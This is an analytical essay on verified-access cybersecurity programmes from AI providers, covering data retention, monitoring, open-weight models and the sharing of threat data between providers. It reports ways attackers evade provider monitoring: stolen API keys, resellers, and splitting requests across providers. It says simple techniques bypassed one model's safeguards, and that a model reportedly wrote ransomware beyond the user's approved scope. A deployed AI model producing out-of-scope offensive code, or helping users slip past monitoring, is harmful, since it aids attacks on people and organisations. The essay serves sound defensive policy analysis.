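A testing firm can apply if it has any one of these in its own name: an accreditation, full membership of an international forum for incident responders, authority to assign numbers in the CVE catalogue of known vulnerabilities, or a recent credit in that catalogue for finding a vulnerability. A smaller firm with none of these needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and recent proof of its work, such as a client reference. Meeting the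 requirements does not guarantee approval.

An organisation applying for Specialized Access must show that it is allowed to test systems such as power grids or the networks that transfer money between banks. It must also explain what work it can't do with Red Team Access. Anthropic reviews each application with the US government. Most operators of critical infrastructure don't need this tier, because ordinary defence of a power grid falls under Defense Access.

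Each tier covers work on the organisation's own systems and bug-bounty research that members do independently. Work for clients needs a second approval. Penetration-testing firms work mostly for clients, so they generally need both approvals before they can use the programme for their ordinary business. Even then, the firm's own staff must operate the model, and the client may receive only finished work that the staff have reviewed.

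Anthropic prohibits some activities at every tier, including extortion, election interference, physical damage, the mass destruction of data or devices, and denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system until it stops working. It also prohibits any request with stated malicious intent. Approved users may still get refusals for permitted work.

### OpenAI's Blue and Red levels

OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber is now called Daybreak. OpenAI offers it at two levels and allows its use only on systems that users own or have explicit permission to test.

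Individuals and organisations can apply for Daybreak Blue. It makes several of OpenAI's general models less likely to refuse defensive tasks such as malware analysis, incident response and patch checking. Daybreak Red is for approved businesses that do penetration testing or develop exploits. It adds access to GPT-5.6 Cyber, a model that OpenAI trained for security work. Red also reduces refusals on GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 models, all of which keep their standard safeguards under Blue. GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI rates as Critical, requires a further approval.

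An individual who wants Blue must be at least 18, have a paid plan, prove their identity and own a physical security key, a small device that helps confirm who is signing in. A passkey stored on a phone doesn't count. These rules make it much harder for a thief to take over a trusted account, but they can also lock out its owner. OpenAI warns in its troubleshooting guide that someone who loses every sign-in method and recovery key may lose the account permanently.

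In *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), OpenAI reports the results of testing how often its models respond to advanced requests, such as those about combining exploits or getting past a login.

| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

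At the time, Blue removed the separate filters that screen security requests to GPT-5.6 Sol. The first two rows differ very little, which shows that the model itself refused nearly all the advanced requests even without the filters. The test doesn't measure the routine defensive work that Blue is meant for, where the filters may matter much more. Much depends on who is approved for Red, because an attacker who obtained access would get help with almost all the advanced requests, just as an honest tester does.

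Monitoring continues after approval. OpenAI runs its automated checks on GPT-5.6 Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber, and acknowledges that these checks may occasionally flag legitimate research. Reduced refusals are off by default, so administrators have to choose which staff or projects get them.

OpenAI's rules on work for clients are less clear than Anthropic's. OpenAI lets users test systems they don't own if they have explicit authorisation, but it also says that Daybreak is for internal use and must not be used to serve customers. A consultancy would be wise to ask OpenAI whether its client work is allowed before relying on Daybreak.

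### What verification can and can't prove

Verification gives a provider fairly good evidence of who an applicant is and where they work, and the higher tiers add some evidence of their record. It can't show why that person sends a particular request three months later, or whether a server's owner has agreed to a test. When an in-house team confirms to Anthropic that someone approves each test in advance, Anthropic has to trust the team to follow that procedure. A good record doesn't guarantee legitimate use either, since the extortionist in Anthropic's September report claimed to have earned genuine bug bounties.

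OpenAI advises organisations to write down which systems and actions they have authorised, and to check an agent's proposed actions against that list. This can stop an honest team's agent from straying onto someone else's network, but it does much less against a dishonest team, because the team writes the list.

Even imperfect verification can reduce the share of attackers among approved users. As a hypothetical example, suppose 10,000 honest professionals and 10 attackers apply, and the provider approves 90% of the professionals and 10% of the attackers. It admits 9,000 honest users and one attacker, so the share of attackers falls from about one in 1,000 to about one in 9,000. But it also turns away 1,000 honest people to keep out nine attackers, and the one attacker it admits gets far more help than before.

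That attacker may also be harder to find. A request for a complex exploit is unusual enough among ordinary users to deserve attention, but it is part of the job for approved penetration testers, so it is almost no help in identifying the dishonest ones. The provider has to rely more on other evidence, such as a complaint from the owner of a target.

Helton compares verified access with the "know your customer" rules for banks. A bank identifies each customer, learns what activity is normal for that customer, and examines higher-risk customers more closely. The comparison is apt and explains why verification has to continue after approval. But a bank can usually see where a payment goes, while an AI provider may not learn what a customer does with an answer.

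Helton found that Anthropic's check in April "wasn't exactly robust". His approval did not cover ransomware, but he reports that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote some for him anyway. Anthropic had apparently identified him correctly, so the failure was in the model's remaining safeguards. Anthropic introduced the current tiers, which require stricter evidence for offensive work, six months later, so his experience is weak evidence of how they perform.

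OpenAI tells applicants on its *Request Daybreak Access* form that the extra information it collects for verification is "not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and works alongside its other safeguards. A verified name still gives investigators somewhere to start and gives the user something to lose. It will deter a criminal using someone else's identity much less than a consultant with a career to protect.

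### Challenging a decision

A researcher may need to challenge a blocked request, a suspended account or a rejected application, and the routes differ.

If OpenAI blocks a clearly defensive request from an approved user, the user can send support staff the exact message, the request's ID and a short redacted description of the task. OpenAI asks users not to include exploit targets or confidential information about other people. This protects clients, but a tester may have to argue for a request without the details that would best explain it. Support staff also handle appeals against suspensions.

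They can't overturn a failed verification or explain which checks led to it. Applicants can sometimes try again, but this is hard to do well without knowing what went wrong. OpenAI also removed some individuals' access to Blue after correcting a technical problem in its verification process. It apologised and called the problem its own error, but the people affected had to reapply under the current rules, with no guarantee of regaining access.

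Anthropic lets a rejected applicant apply again after seven days, and recommends this if something has changed or the applicant has stronger evidence. Applicants can't edit a submitted application. Someone who asks for Red Team Access but qualifies only for Defense Access gets the lower tier while Anthropic reviews the rest. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

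Neither company's published rules mention an appeal to anyone outside the company. That omission may be tolerable when a request is only delayed, but it is harder to defend when the provider's decision affects whether a small firm can do its work, particularly if the firm never learns the reason.

### Stored conversations

Many businesses have zero data retention, under which the provider doesn't store their requests or the model's answers. This protects their data if someone breaks into the provider's systems, and it may be the only way they can meet their own legal duties. But it also prevents the provider from comparing the text of conversations over days or weeks to recognise a pattern.

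Anthropic therefore began requiring storage for its most capable models on 9 June 2026, when it released Fable 5. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that the company keeps requests and answers for 30 days to look for such patterns, then deletes them unless an automated system has flagged them or the law requires otherwise. The change affected organisations that previously had zero retention, since Anthropic already stored conversations from its consumer plans. By default, no employee can read the stored text. A small group of approved reviewers can read it in limited circumstances, such as when an automated system flags it, and a log they can't alter records each access.

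Security researchers have more reason than most to worry about stored conversations, because theirs can contain unpatched vulnerabilities or confidential details of a client's network. A thief could use these to find targets. The Cyber Verification Program nevertheless requires retention unless the organisation has an exemption, and Daybreak doesn't include zero retention by default.

A month of text may still be too little for some kinds of monitoring. In Khilar's calculations, the best possible test could need about nine weeks to detect a campaign that differs only slightly from honest use. A provider could delete the conversations but keep its monitor's scores for longer, since the scores would reveal much less about its customers.

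*Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a compromise that Anthropic designed with more than 100 businesses. The customer stores the conversations in its own cloud account. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a moving window of them for signs of serious misuse, including stolen credentials, and send any flags to the customer, whose staff investigate. Anthropic planned to introduce the system in phases from autumn 2026. In the meantime, eligible customers can use the Fable models internally with zero retention, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*.

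This should work well if a thief has stolen a bank employee's password, because the bank also wants to catch the thief. It works less well if the customer is the attacker and receives the flags about its own behaviour. Anthropic's classifiers would presumably still check individual requests as they arrive, but the stored data was supposed to reveal the wider pattern across requests.

OpenAI took a different approach in August, when it said it could offer its most advanced models to businesses without retaining their data, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes the system, Private Safety Processing. The content stays on infrastructure the customer controls, or on OpenAI's machines under encryption keys only the customer holds. Automated systems look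 for patterns across related conversations and send OpenAI the type and severity of any risk they find. OpenAI can act on that information, but its staff can't read the conversations, even after they are flagged.

The provider can therefore act against a dishonest customer without relying on that customer to report itself, but correcting mistakes is harder. If the system flags an authorised penetration test, no one at OpenAI can read the conversation and see the error, so the customer has to investigate and may need to share evidence voluntarily. A tester who has promised a client confidentiality must then choose between keeping that promise in full and making the strongest appeal.

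Customers can't always count on zero retention either. By default, OpenAI keeps API logs for up to 30 days to detect abuse. It also reserves the right to withdraw zero retention for particular customers and models, with written notice, if this is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. Its staff may then read content that its classifiers flag.

### Unequal access

Independent researchers can get only the lower level of access at either company, and the two lower levels differ in usefulness. Anthropic's, Defense Access, includes Mythos 5.2, one of its most capable models. OpenAI's, Daybreak Blue, reduces refusals for individuals on some models but not on GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's strongest. OpenAI says it is working on extending reduced refusals on GPT-6 Astra to Blue users.

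Treating organisations differently from individuals is arguably reasonable when the work involves developing exploits, because organisations can run background checks, control the devices their staff use and hold someone responsible for each test. But Anthropic's rules only partly reflect this reasoning. A researcher with dozens of CVE credits can't apply for Red Team Access as an individual, although a firm can meet the evidence requirement with one recent credit. Forming a company may not help immediately, because the new company would need a credit or another accepted proof in its own name, or else a year of registration and a second certified tester.

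Applying for access also takes more work per person at a small firm. A large company probably already has managed devices, a current security certificate and staff who can complete the application. A firm with two testers has to arrange all this between jobs, and it may lose work while it waits for an answer, because larger competitors that already have access can offer faster or cheaper testing.

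Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations lobbied Anthropic for two months to get Mythos Preview before the company expanded access to more than 200 companies and governments. Formal criteria are better than lobbying because a small firm can at least see what it needs to provide. But Anthropic and OpenAI still decide which security companies can use their best tools, and they earn money from the companies they approve.

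Access also depends on where a researcher works. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. At launch, only a set of American organisations could use Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic said it was working with the US government to expand access abroad. A European grid operator that wants Specialized Access has to accept that a foreign government will be involved in reviewing its application.

American export controls had an even broader effect. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality immediately, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Researchers whose work depended on Fable 5 lost access for more than two weeks, though they had done nothing wrong.

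An earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page listed other reasons why an organisation might not qualify: the local legal environment, and the risk that someone could divert the model's abilities to other uses or compel the organisation to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These are real risks that ordinary identity checks wouldn't reveal. But a researcher can't change her country's laws, and an honest firm may be unable to prove that its government will never make demands on it.

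Recognised qualifications matter less for defensive work than for offensive testing. A self-taught volunteer who maintains an open-source program can apply for Defense Access with an identity document and a description of the work. For offensive testing, Anthropic's examples include certifications such as OSCP and CREST. In-house teams can offer public research or a redacted test report instead, but small testing firms without the other proofs need two certified testers. Relying on certificates favours people whose employers pay for the exams and people in countries where the certificates are common.

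Some of the help that providers offer defenders doesn't require direct access to a model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes tools that run Mythos 5 in the background and return only a defined result, such as a suggested patch. Anthropic argues that this is much less risky because the user can't steer the model towards an exploit. It has also set aside $35 million in credits for organisations that secure open-source software. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* invites critical infrastructure organisations, nonprofits and open-source maintainers to apply for subsidised access, but doesn't guarantee it.

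A hospital or a volunteer maintainer may need only a good patch, but an independent researcher studying a new type of flaw needs to ask questions that the tool's designers did not anticipate. The fairest improvement for that researcher would be to let individuals qualify for the higher access levels with a record of responsibly reported vulnerabilities and a system owner's confirmation of each test. Providers would have to do more work than checking a company's certificate, but they would gain evidence of permission, which their present checks mostly lack.

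## Do safeguards matter if attackers can go elsewhere?

Honest researchers have to pass a provider's checks, but an attacker who is refused can switch to another provider's model, a model that no provider monitors, or someone else's account. The first provider's safeguards don't affect work done elsewhere, and that provider may never learn about it.

### What one provider cannot see

Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run, leave the largest gap. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that a company that publishes a model's files permanently loses the ability to monitor everyone who uses it, ban them, or withdraw the model. Some people use open-weight models through a hosting company, which could run its own monitors, but nobody has to use a hosting company. Before release, the developer can train the model to refuse harmful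 requests, but anyone with the files can often undo that training easily. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, also warns that people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards.

Even a provider that tracks requests over time, known as stateful monitoring, can't see activity on a rival's service, because its records cover only its own. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age*, a plan published in April 2026, describes attackers who already use several models, accounts and platforms.

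A reseller buys access to a model and sells it on, so the provider may see the reseller's account but not the people using it. Some resellers sell stolen access. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group, GTG-50021, that advertised cheap access to Claude. The group secretly sent its customers' requests to a different model, stole their Anthropic credentials and sold the credentials to other resellers. Anthropic would not have received the diverted requests, and the stolen credentials would let strangers send requests from honest customers' accounts.

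Thieves also want API keys, the secret codes that programs send with each request so the provider knows which customer to bill. A key identifies the account but not the person using it. Anthropic notes that thieves can sell a stolen key or run attacks at the owner's expense. One criminal stole an AI company's keys to several providers' services, so each provider could have seen part of the criminal's work under the victim company's name.

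### A month on other people's keys

In spring 2026 a French-speaking hacktivist, whom Anthropic labels GTG-50029, used Claude to attack European political parties, media organisations, think tanks and the software companies that serve them. The campaign lasted a month and relied entirely on stolen keys. The hacktivist targeted 42 organisations and broke into at least 14.

Anthropic estimates that the hacktivist took 12 to 26 gigabytes of data. The data included records of party donors and members, a mailbox of 15,000 messages, and student applications, some of them from minors. About 140,000 records from a campaign-management platform included people's political opinions. The hacktivist also used AI to build a search engine, filled it with tens of millions of rows of stolen data, and published a service for searching by name for people affiliated with the targeted movement.

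Anthropic doesn't name the owners of the keys. Suppose one was a retailer that had used Claude for a year to answer shoppers' questions. Its clean record would be good evidence about the retailer but none about a stranger who had taken its key.

The account's record could delay detection. If the retailer had sent 100,000 harmless requests and the thief sent 500 harmful ones, about 0.5% of the account's history would be harmful, and the per-user monitor that Brown and colleagues built was less precise when that share was small. A provider would do better to compare this week's requests with the customer's earlier ones. If a shop assistant's key is suddenly used for work on political parties' websites, the provider should call the retailer.

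A sudden change in how a key is used doesn't prove theft, because the company may have started a new project. But the owner can say whether the work is theirs, so a stolen key is easier to deal with than most questions of intent.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Britain's AISI tested two open-weight models and estimated, in results published in July 2026, that such models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months on security tasks. The gap had been six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Barry later estimated, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, is six to seven months behind. Mantell and Stewart (2026) included that finding in their 23 October summary of recent work in *The Epoch Brief*.

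The newest comparison, from 8 December, is AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). It compares Kimi, an open-weight model that China's Moonshot AI released in October and whose files it published in November, with Mythos 5, a closed model from June. Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, an article on the news site The Record, reports that Kimi completed the attack on a small simulated company network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. Ten attempts are too few to show which is better, but Kimi was clearly in the same range. It refused none of the tasks, and each successful attack cost about $42.

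By December, though, Mythos 5 was no longer among the strongest closed models. Neither it nor Kimi could complete Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network. With their security safeguards switched off, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026).

The gap also varies by task. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reported that in a joint British and American test, the leading US models produced full exploits in 20 of 41 tasks, while Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, and GLM-5.2 produced none. GLM-5.3 later completed three of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported that this was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model,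 but that it was still behind the leading closed models.

A lag of a few months matters when models improve this quickly. In February, AISI estimated that the length of tasks models can complete was doubling every 4.7 months. If that pace held, the best closed models could complete tasks about 1.8 times as long as the best open-weight models could with a four-month lag, and about 2.8 times as long with a seven-month lag. These figures are rough because the estimates come from different tests and progress is uneven.

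### The argument that restrictions mainly burden defenders

Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, concluded from the shrinking gap that nobody can now reserve these capabilities for well-meaning users. He interpreted a warning about AI from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, as expressing the same view. If so, an attacker who gets a refusal switches to another model, while an honest defender who follows the rules goes without help.

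Z.ai takes a similar position and has an obvious interest in doing so. Baptista and Chen report for Reuters that the company wants open-source developers and small security teams to have access to advanced defensive tools, rather than have a few closed-model companies control them. Government scrutiny may add to the imbalance. The White House's voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models reportedly leaves out open-source ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

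But defenders can change models too. Suppose a provider refuses 10,000 defenders and 100 attackers, and 90% of each group switches to an equally good model. The refusals then leave 1,000 defenders without help and stop ten attackers. The safeguard does less good and less harm than if nobody could switch, but the ratio is still 100 defenders for each attacker. If only half the defenders can switch, while 90% of attackers still can, 5,000 defenders lose help and the ratio rises to 500 to one. The argument therefore depends on whether attackers switch more easily than defenders.

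Some defenders can switch to other models. Hugging Face, an AI company, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI models tried to break in. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* cites tests in which GLM-5.2 did well against leading closed models at investigating incidents and finding vulnerabilities, at half the cost. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted by The Next Web, calls that overstated because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

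Papadatos uses the point to argue against releasing dangerous capabilities openly, but it also supports the complaint about restrictions. A hospital may need months to approve a new supplier and may not have the staff to run its own model, while a criminal can switch without anyone's approval. Restrictions probably do burden defenders in slow-moving organisations more than specialists who can set up an alternative in an afternoon.

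### What restrictions still achieve

Restricting a strong model can give defenders time to fix flaws before attackers have anything comparable. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave it only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic post by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), reports that these organisations used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. The post acknowledges that similarly capable models had arrived by September, so the head start lasted about five months at most.

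Z.ai also accepted that delay has some value. In August it delayed publishing GLM-5.3's files by two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safeguards, and gave selected security partners early access, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Two weeks is enough time for partners to look for urgent flaws in their own products, but most organisations need much longer to install the resulting patches.

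Finding a flaw doesn't protect users until they have the fix. Mozilla publishes some fixes for its Firefox browser before it delivers them to users. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) report that GLM-5.3 worked out the flaws from these fixes and compromised six recent Firefox releases. An attack that could read a visitor's files took only $1,000 worth of computing. Delaying attackers therefore helps much more if software makers use the time to shorten the gap between publishing a fix and delivering it.

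Restrictions may also keep the most useful help away from attackers, since a substitute that is several months behind can't do everything the best model can. The Zero Energy results are good evidence of this for difficult targets, but they are much less relevant to a small firm with unpatched machines, which an older model may be able to break into. OpenAI writes that attackers "don’t need the most advanced frontier models" to cause real harm.

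The cases in Anthropic's September report support OpenAI on this point. All the attackers who targeted computer systems used Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models, and Anthropic found no malicious security activity on its more heavily guarded Fable and Mythos models. The safeguards may have kept attackers out, or the attackers may not have needed more capable models. The report covers December 2025 to August 2026, and Fable 5 was publicly available for only about two of those months, so the lack of malicious activity found on it is weak evidence for either explanation.

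The third benefit is that a provider that monitors an attacker can learn which organisations are in danger, warn them, and improve its safeguards. It learns nothing from an attacker who runs GLM-5.3 on a private machine. Fasano and colleagues report that, in simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time and never worked against safeguarded Claude models. Anthropic was testing a competitor's model, but CAISI's finding on self-hosted models is consistent with this result.

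Strict refusals make it harder for a provider to learn about attackers by watching them. Blocking an attacker at the first suspicious request prevents some harm but may push the attacker somewhere nobody is watching. If the provider lets the attacker continue in order to learn more, it helps with the attack in the meantime. A provider could reasonably answer a low-risk question and keep watching the account, but letting an agent break into a real organisation just to gather intelligence would be hard to defend.

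### How OpenAI and Anthropic weigh access

In its April plan, OpenAI writes that advanced security capabilities will "almost certainly" become available around the world. It concludes that the best way to reduce risk is to equip trusted defenders faster than attackers can adapt. It rejects unrestricted release, but argues that limiting these models to a very small number of approved partners "misses the central challenge". Anthropic had announced such a programme that month, though OpenAI doesn't name it.

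Anthropic also expected the capabilities to spread, and said this was one reason to limit the release, so that defenders could prepare first. When it later offered Fable 5 to the public, it blocked high-risk dual-use work until it could better identify trusted users. If these limits give defenders less time than Anthropic expects, honest testers lose help for little benefit. OpenAI's approach risks giving attackers better tools sooner if the company can't vet and monitor people as well as it thinks.

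The companies' policies are now more alike than these statements suggest. Both combine restrictions with access for verified users, and they differ mainly in how quickly they extend that access and to whom.

### What providers share

OpenAI writes in the same plan that "no single lab will have the full picture." It wants AI companies to exchange patterns of abuse, attackers' tactics and technical traces, such as the servers attackers use, through the Frontier Model Forum or a similar body. It also wants a government-led, real-time hub where AI and cloud companies can share information about threats and respond quickly. These are proposals and don't show how much the companies already exchange.

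The Frontier Model Forum's published work is more general. It brings together the member companies' capability thresholds and their advice on threat modelling, which means working out in advance who might misuse a model and how. Companies can use this work to agree on what to look for, but not to find out that a user one of them banned has moved to another. The Forum doesn't list thresholds from Z.ai or Moonshot, which make the leading open-weight models. Even if they took part, they could report little about people who run the models privately.

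Companies share information about particular attackers with each other, with authorities and with some victims, as several of the cases above show. Anthropic also publishes some attackers' network addresses and domain names, which any organisation can look for in its own logs. Companies also receive information from outside, as when Anthropic found one Russian propaganda operation after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a group that investigates Russian mercenaries.

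Providers can share a server address fairly easily because it is short, useful and usually reveals little about honest people. Conversations are much harder to share. If someone splits a set of questions between two providers, using accounts with no email address, payment card or server in common, the companies would have to compare what their customers wrote to find the connection. Contracts and privacy law limit such comparisons, particularly when there is no evidence yet that either customer has done anything wrong. A provider that keeps no conversations, or can't read them, has even less to compare.

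In the United States, a 2015 law protects companies from some lawsuits, including antitrust claims, when they exchange technical signs of an attack. They must first remove personal details they know are unrelated to the threat. The law is better suited to sharing server addresses and malicious files than a long series of ordinary questions. Its future is also uncertain. The Record reported on 8 December that a House spending bill would extend it only briefly.

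Competition also gives providers reasons not to share warnings. A detailed warning can reveal who a provider's customers are, how its monitoring works and what that monitoring missed. Rivals that agree on whom to refuse may also face antitrust questions, even if they do it for security.

If providers copy each other's bans, a penetration tester wrongly banned by one could lose access to every major model, which is a good reason for caution apart from profit. Providers can reduce this risk by sharing evidence, such as a server used in a confirmed attack, instead of only a verdict on a person. Each company can then check the evidence against its own records, and the tester has something specific to dispute.

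### Defences in the target's own network

An intruder can spread the preparation across two providers, a reseller, and an open-weight model, but still has to connect to the target's systems to break in. The target's defenders can see evidence on those systems that no provider has, whichever model the intruder used. They also know which tests they authorised.

Suppose a target's defences stop 80% of intrusion attempts and a provider's safeguards stop 30% (these figures are invented). If the two fail independently, 14% of attempts succeed. If every intruder avoids the provider, 20% succeed, so the target keeps most of its protection. In practice, the safeguards' contribution is probably smaller than six percentage points, because the careless intruders they catch are often ones the target would have stopped anyway.

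Most of the attacks in Anthropic's report used stolen passwords, unpatched devices or services left open to the internet, so ordinary precautions would have helped against them. But GTG-50029 exploited a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software, against at least four victims, who could not have patched it. Even then, an intruder still has to find the data and copy it out, so defenders can limit what each account can reach and set an alert for anyone who exports a whole mailbox.

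AISI's new test networks, like its earlier ones, had nobody defending them. Zero Energy had stronger security controls than the earlier networks and no deliberately planted way in, but the two Astra models still solved it. Organisations that might face the strongest models therefore need both good security settings and someone who can respond to an alarm.

Companies that use AI also need to protect their keys as carefully as their other important passwords, as Anthropic advises. That protects their money and data, and it makes an account's history a better guide to who is using it. But they can't fix every weakness themselves. The 140,000 records with political opinions came from a platform that campaigns used. A party whose supporters' records were on it could not have patched the platform and could only have asked the supplier about its security and stored less information there.
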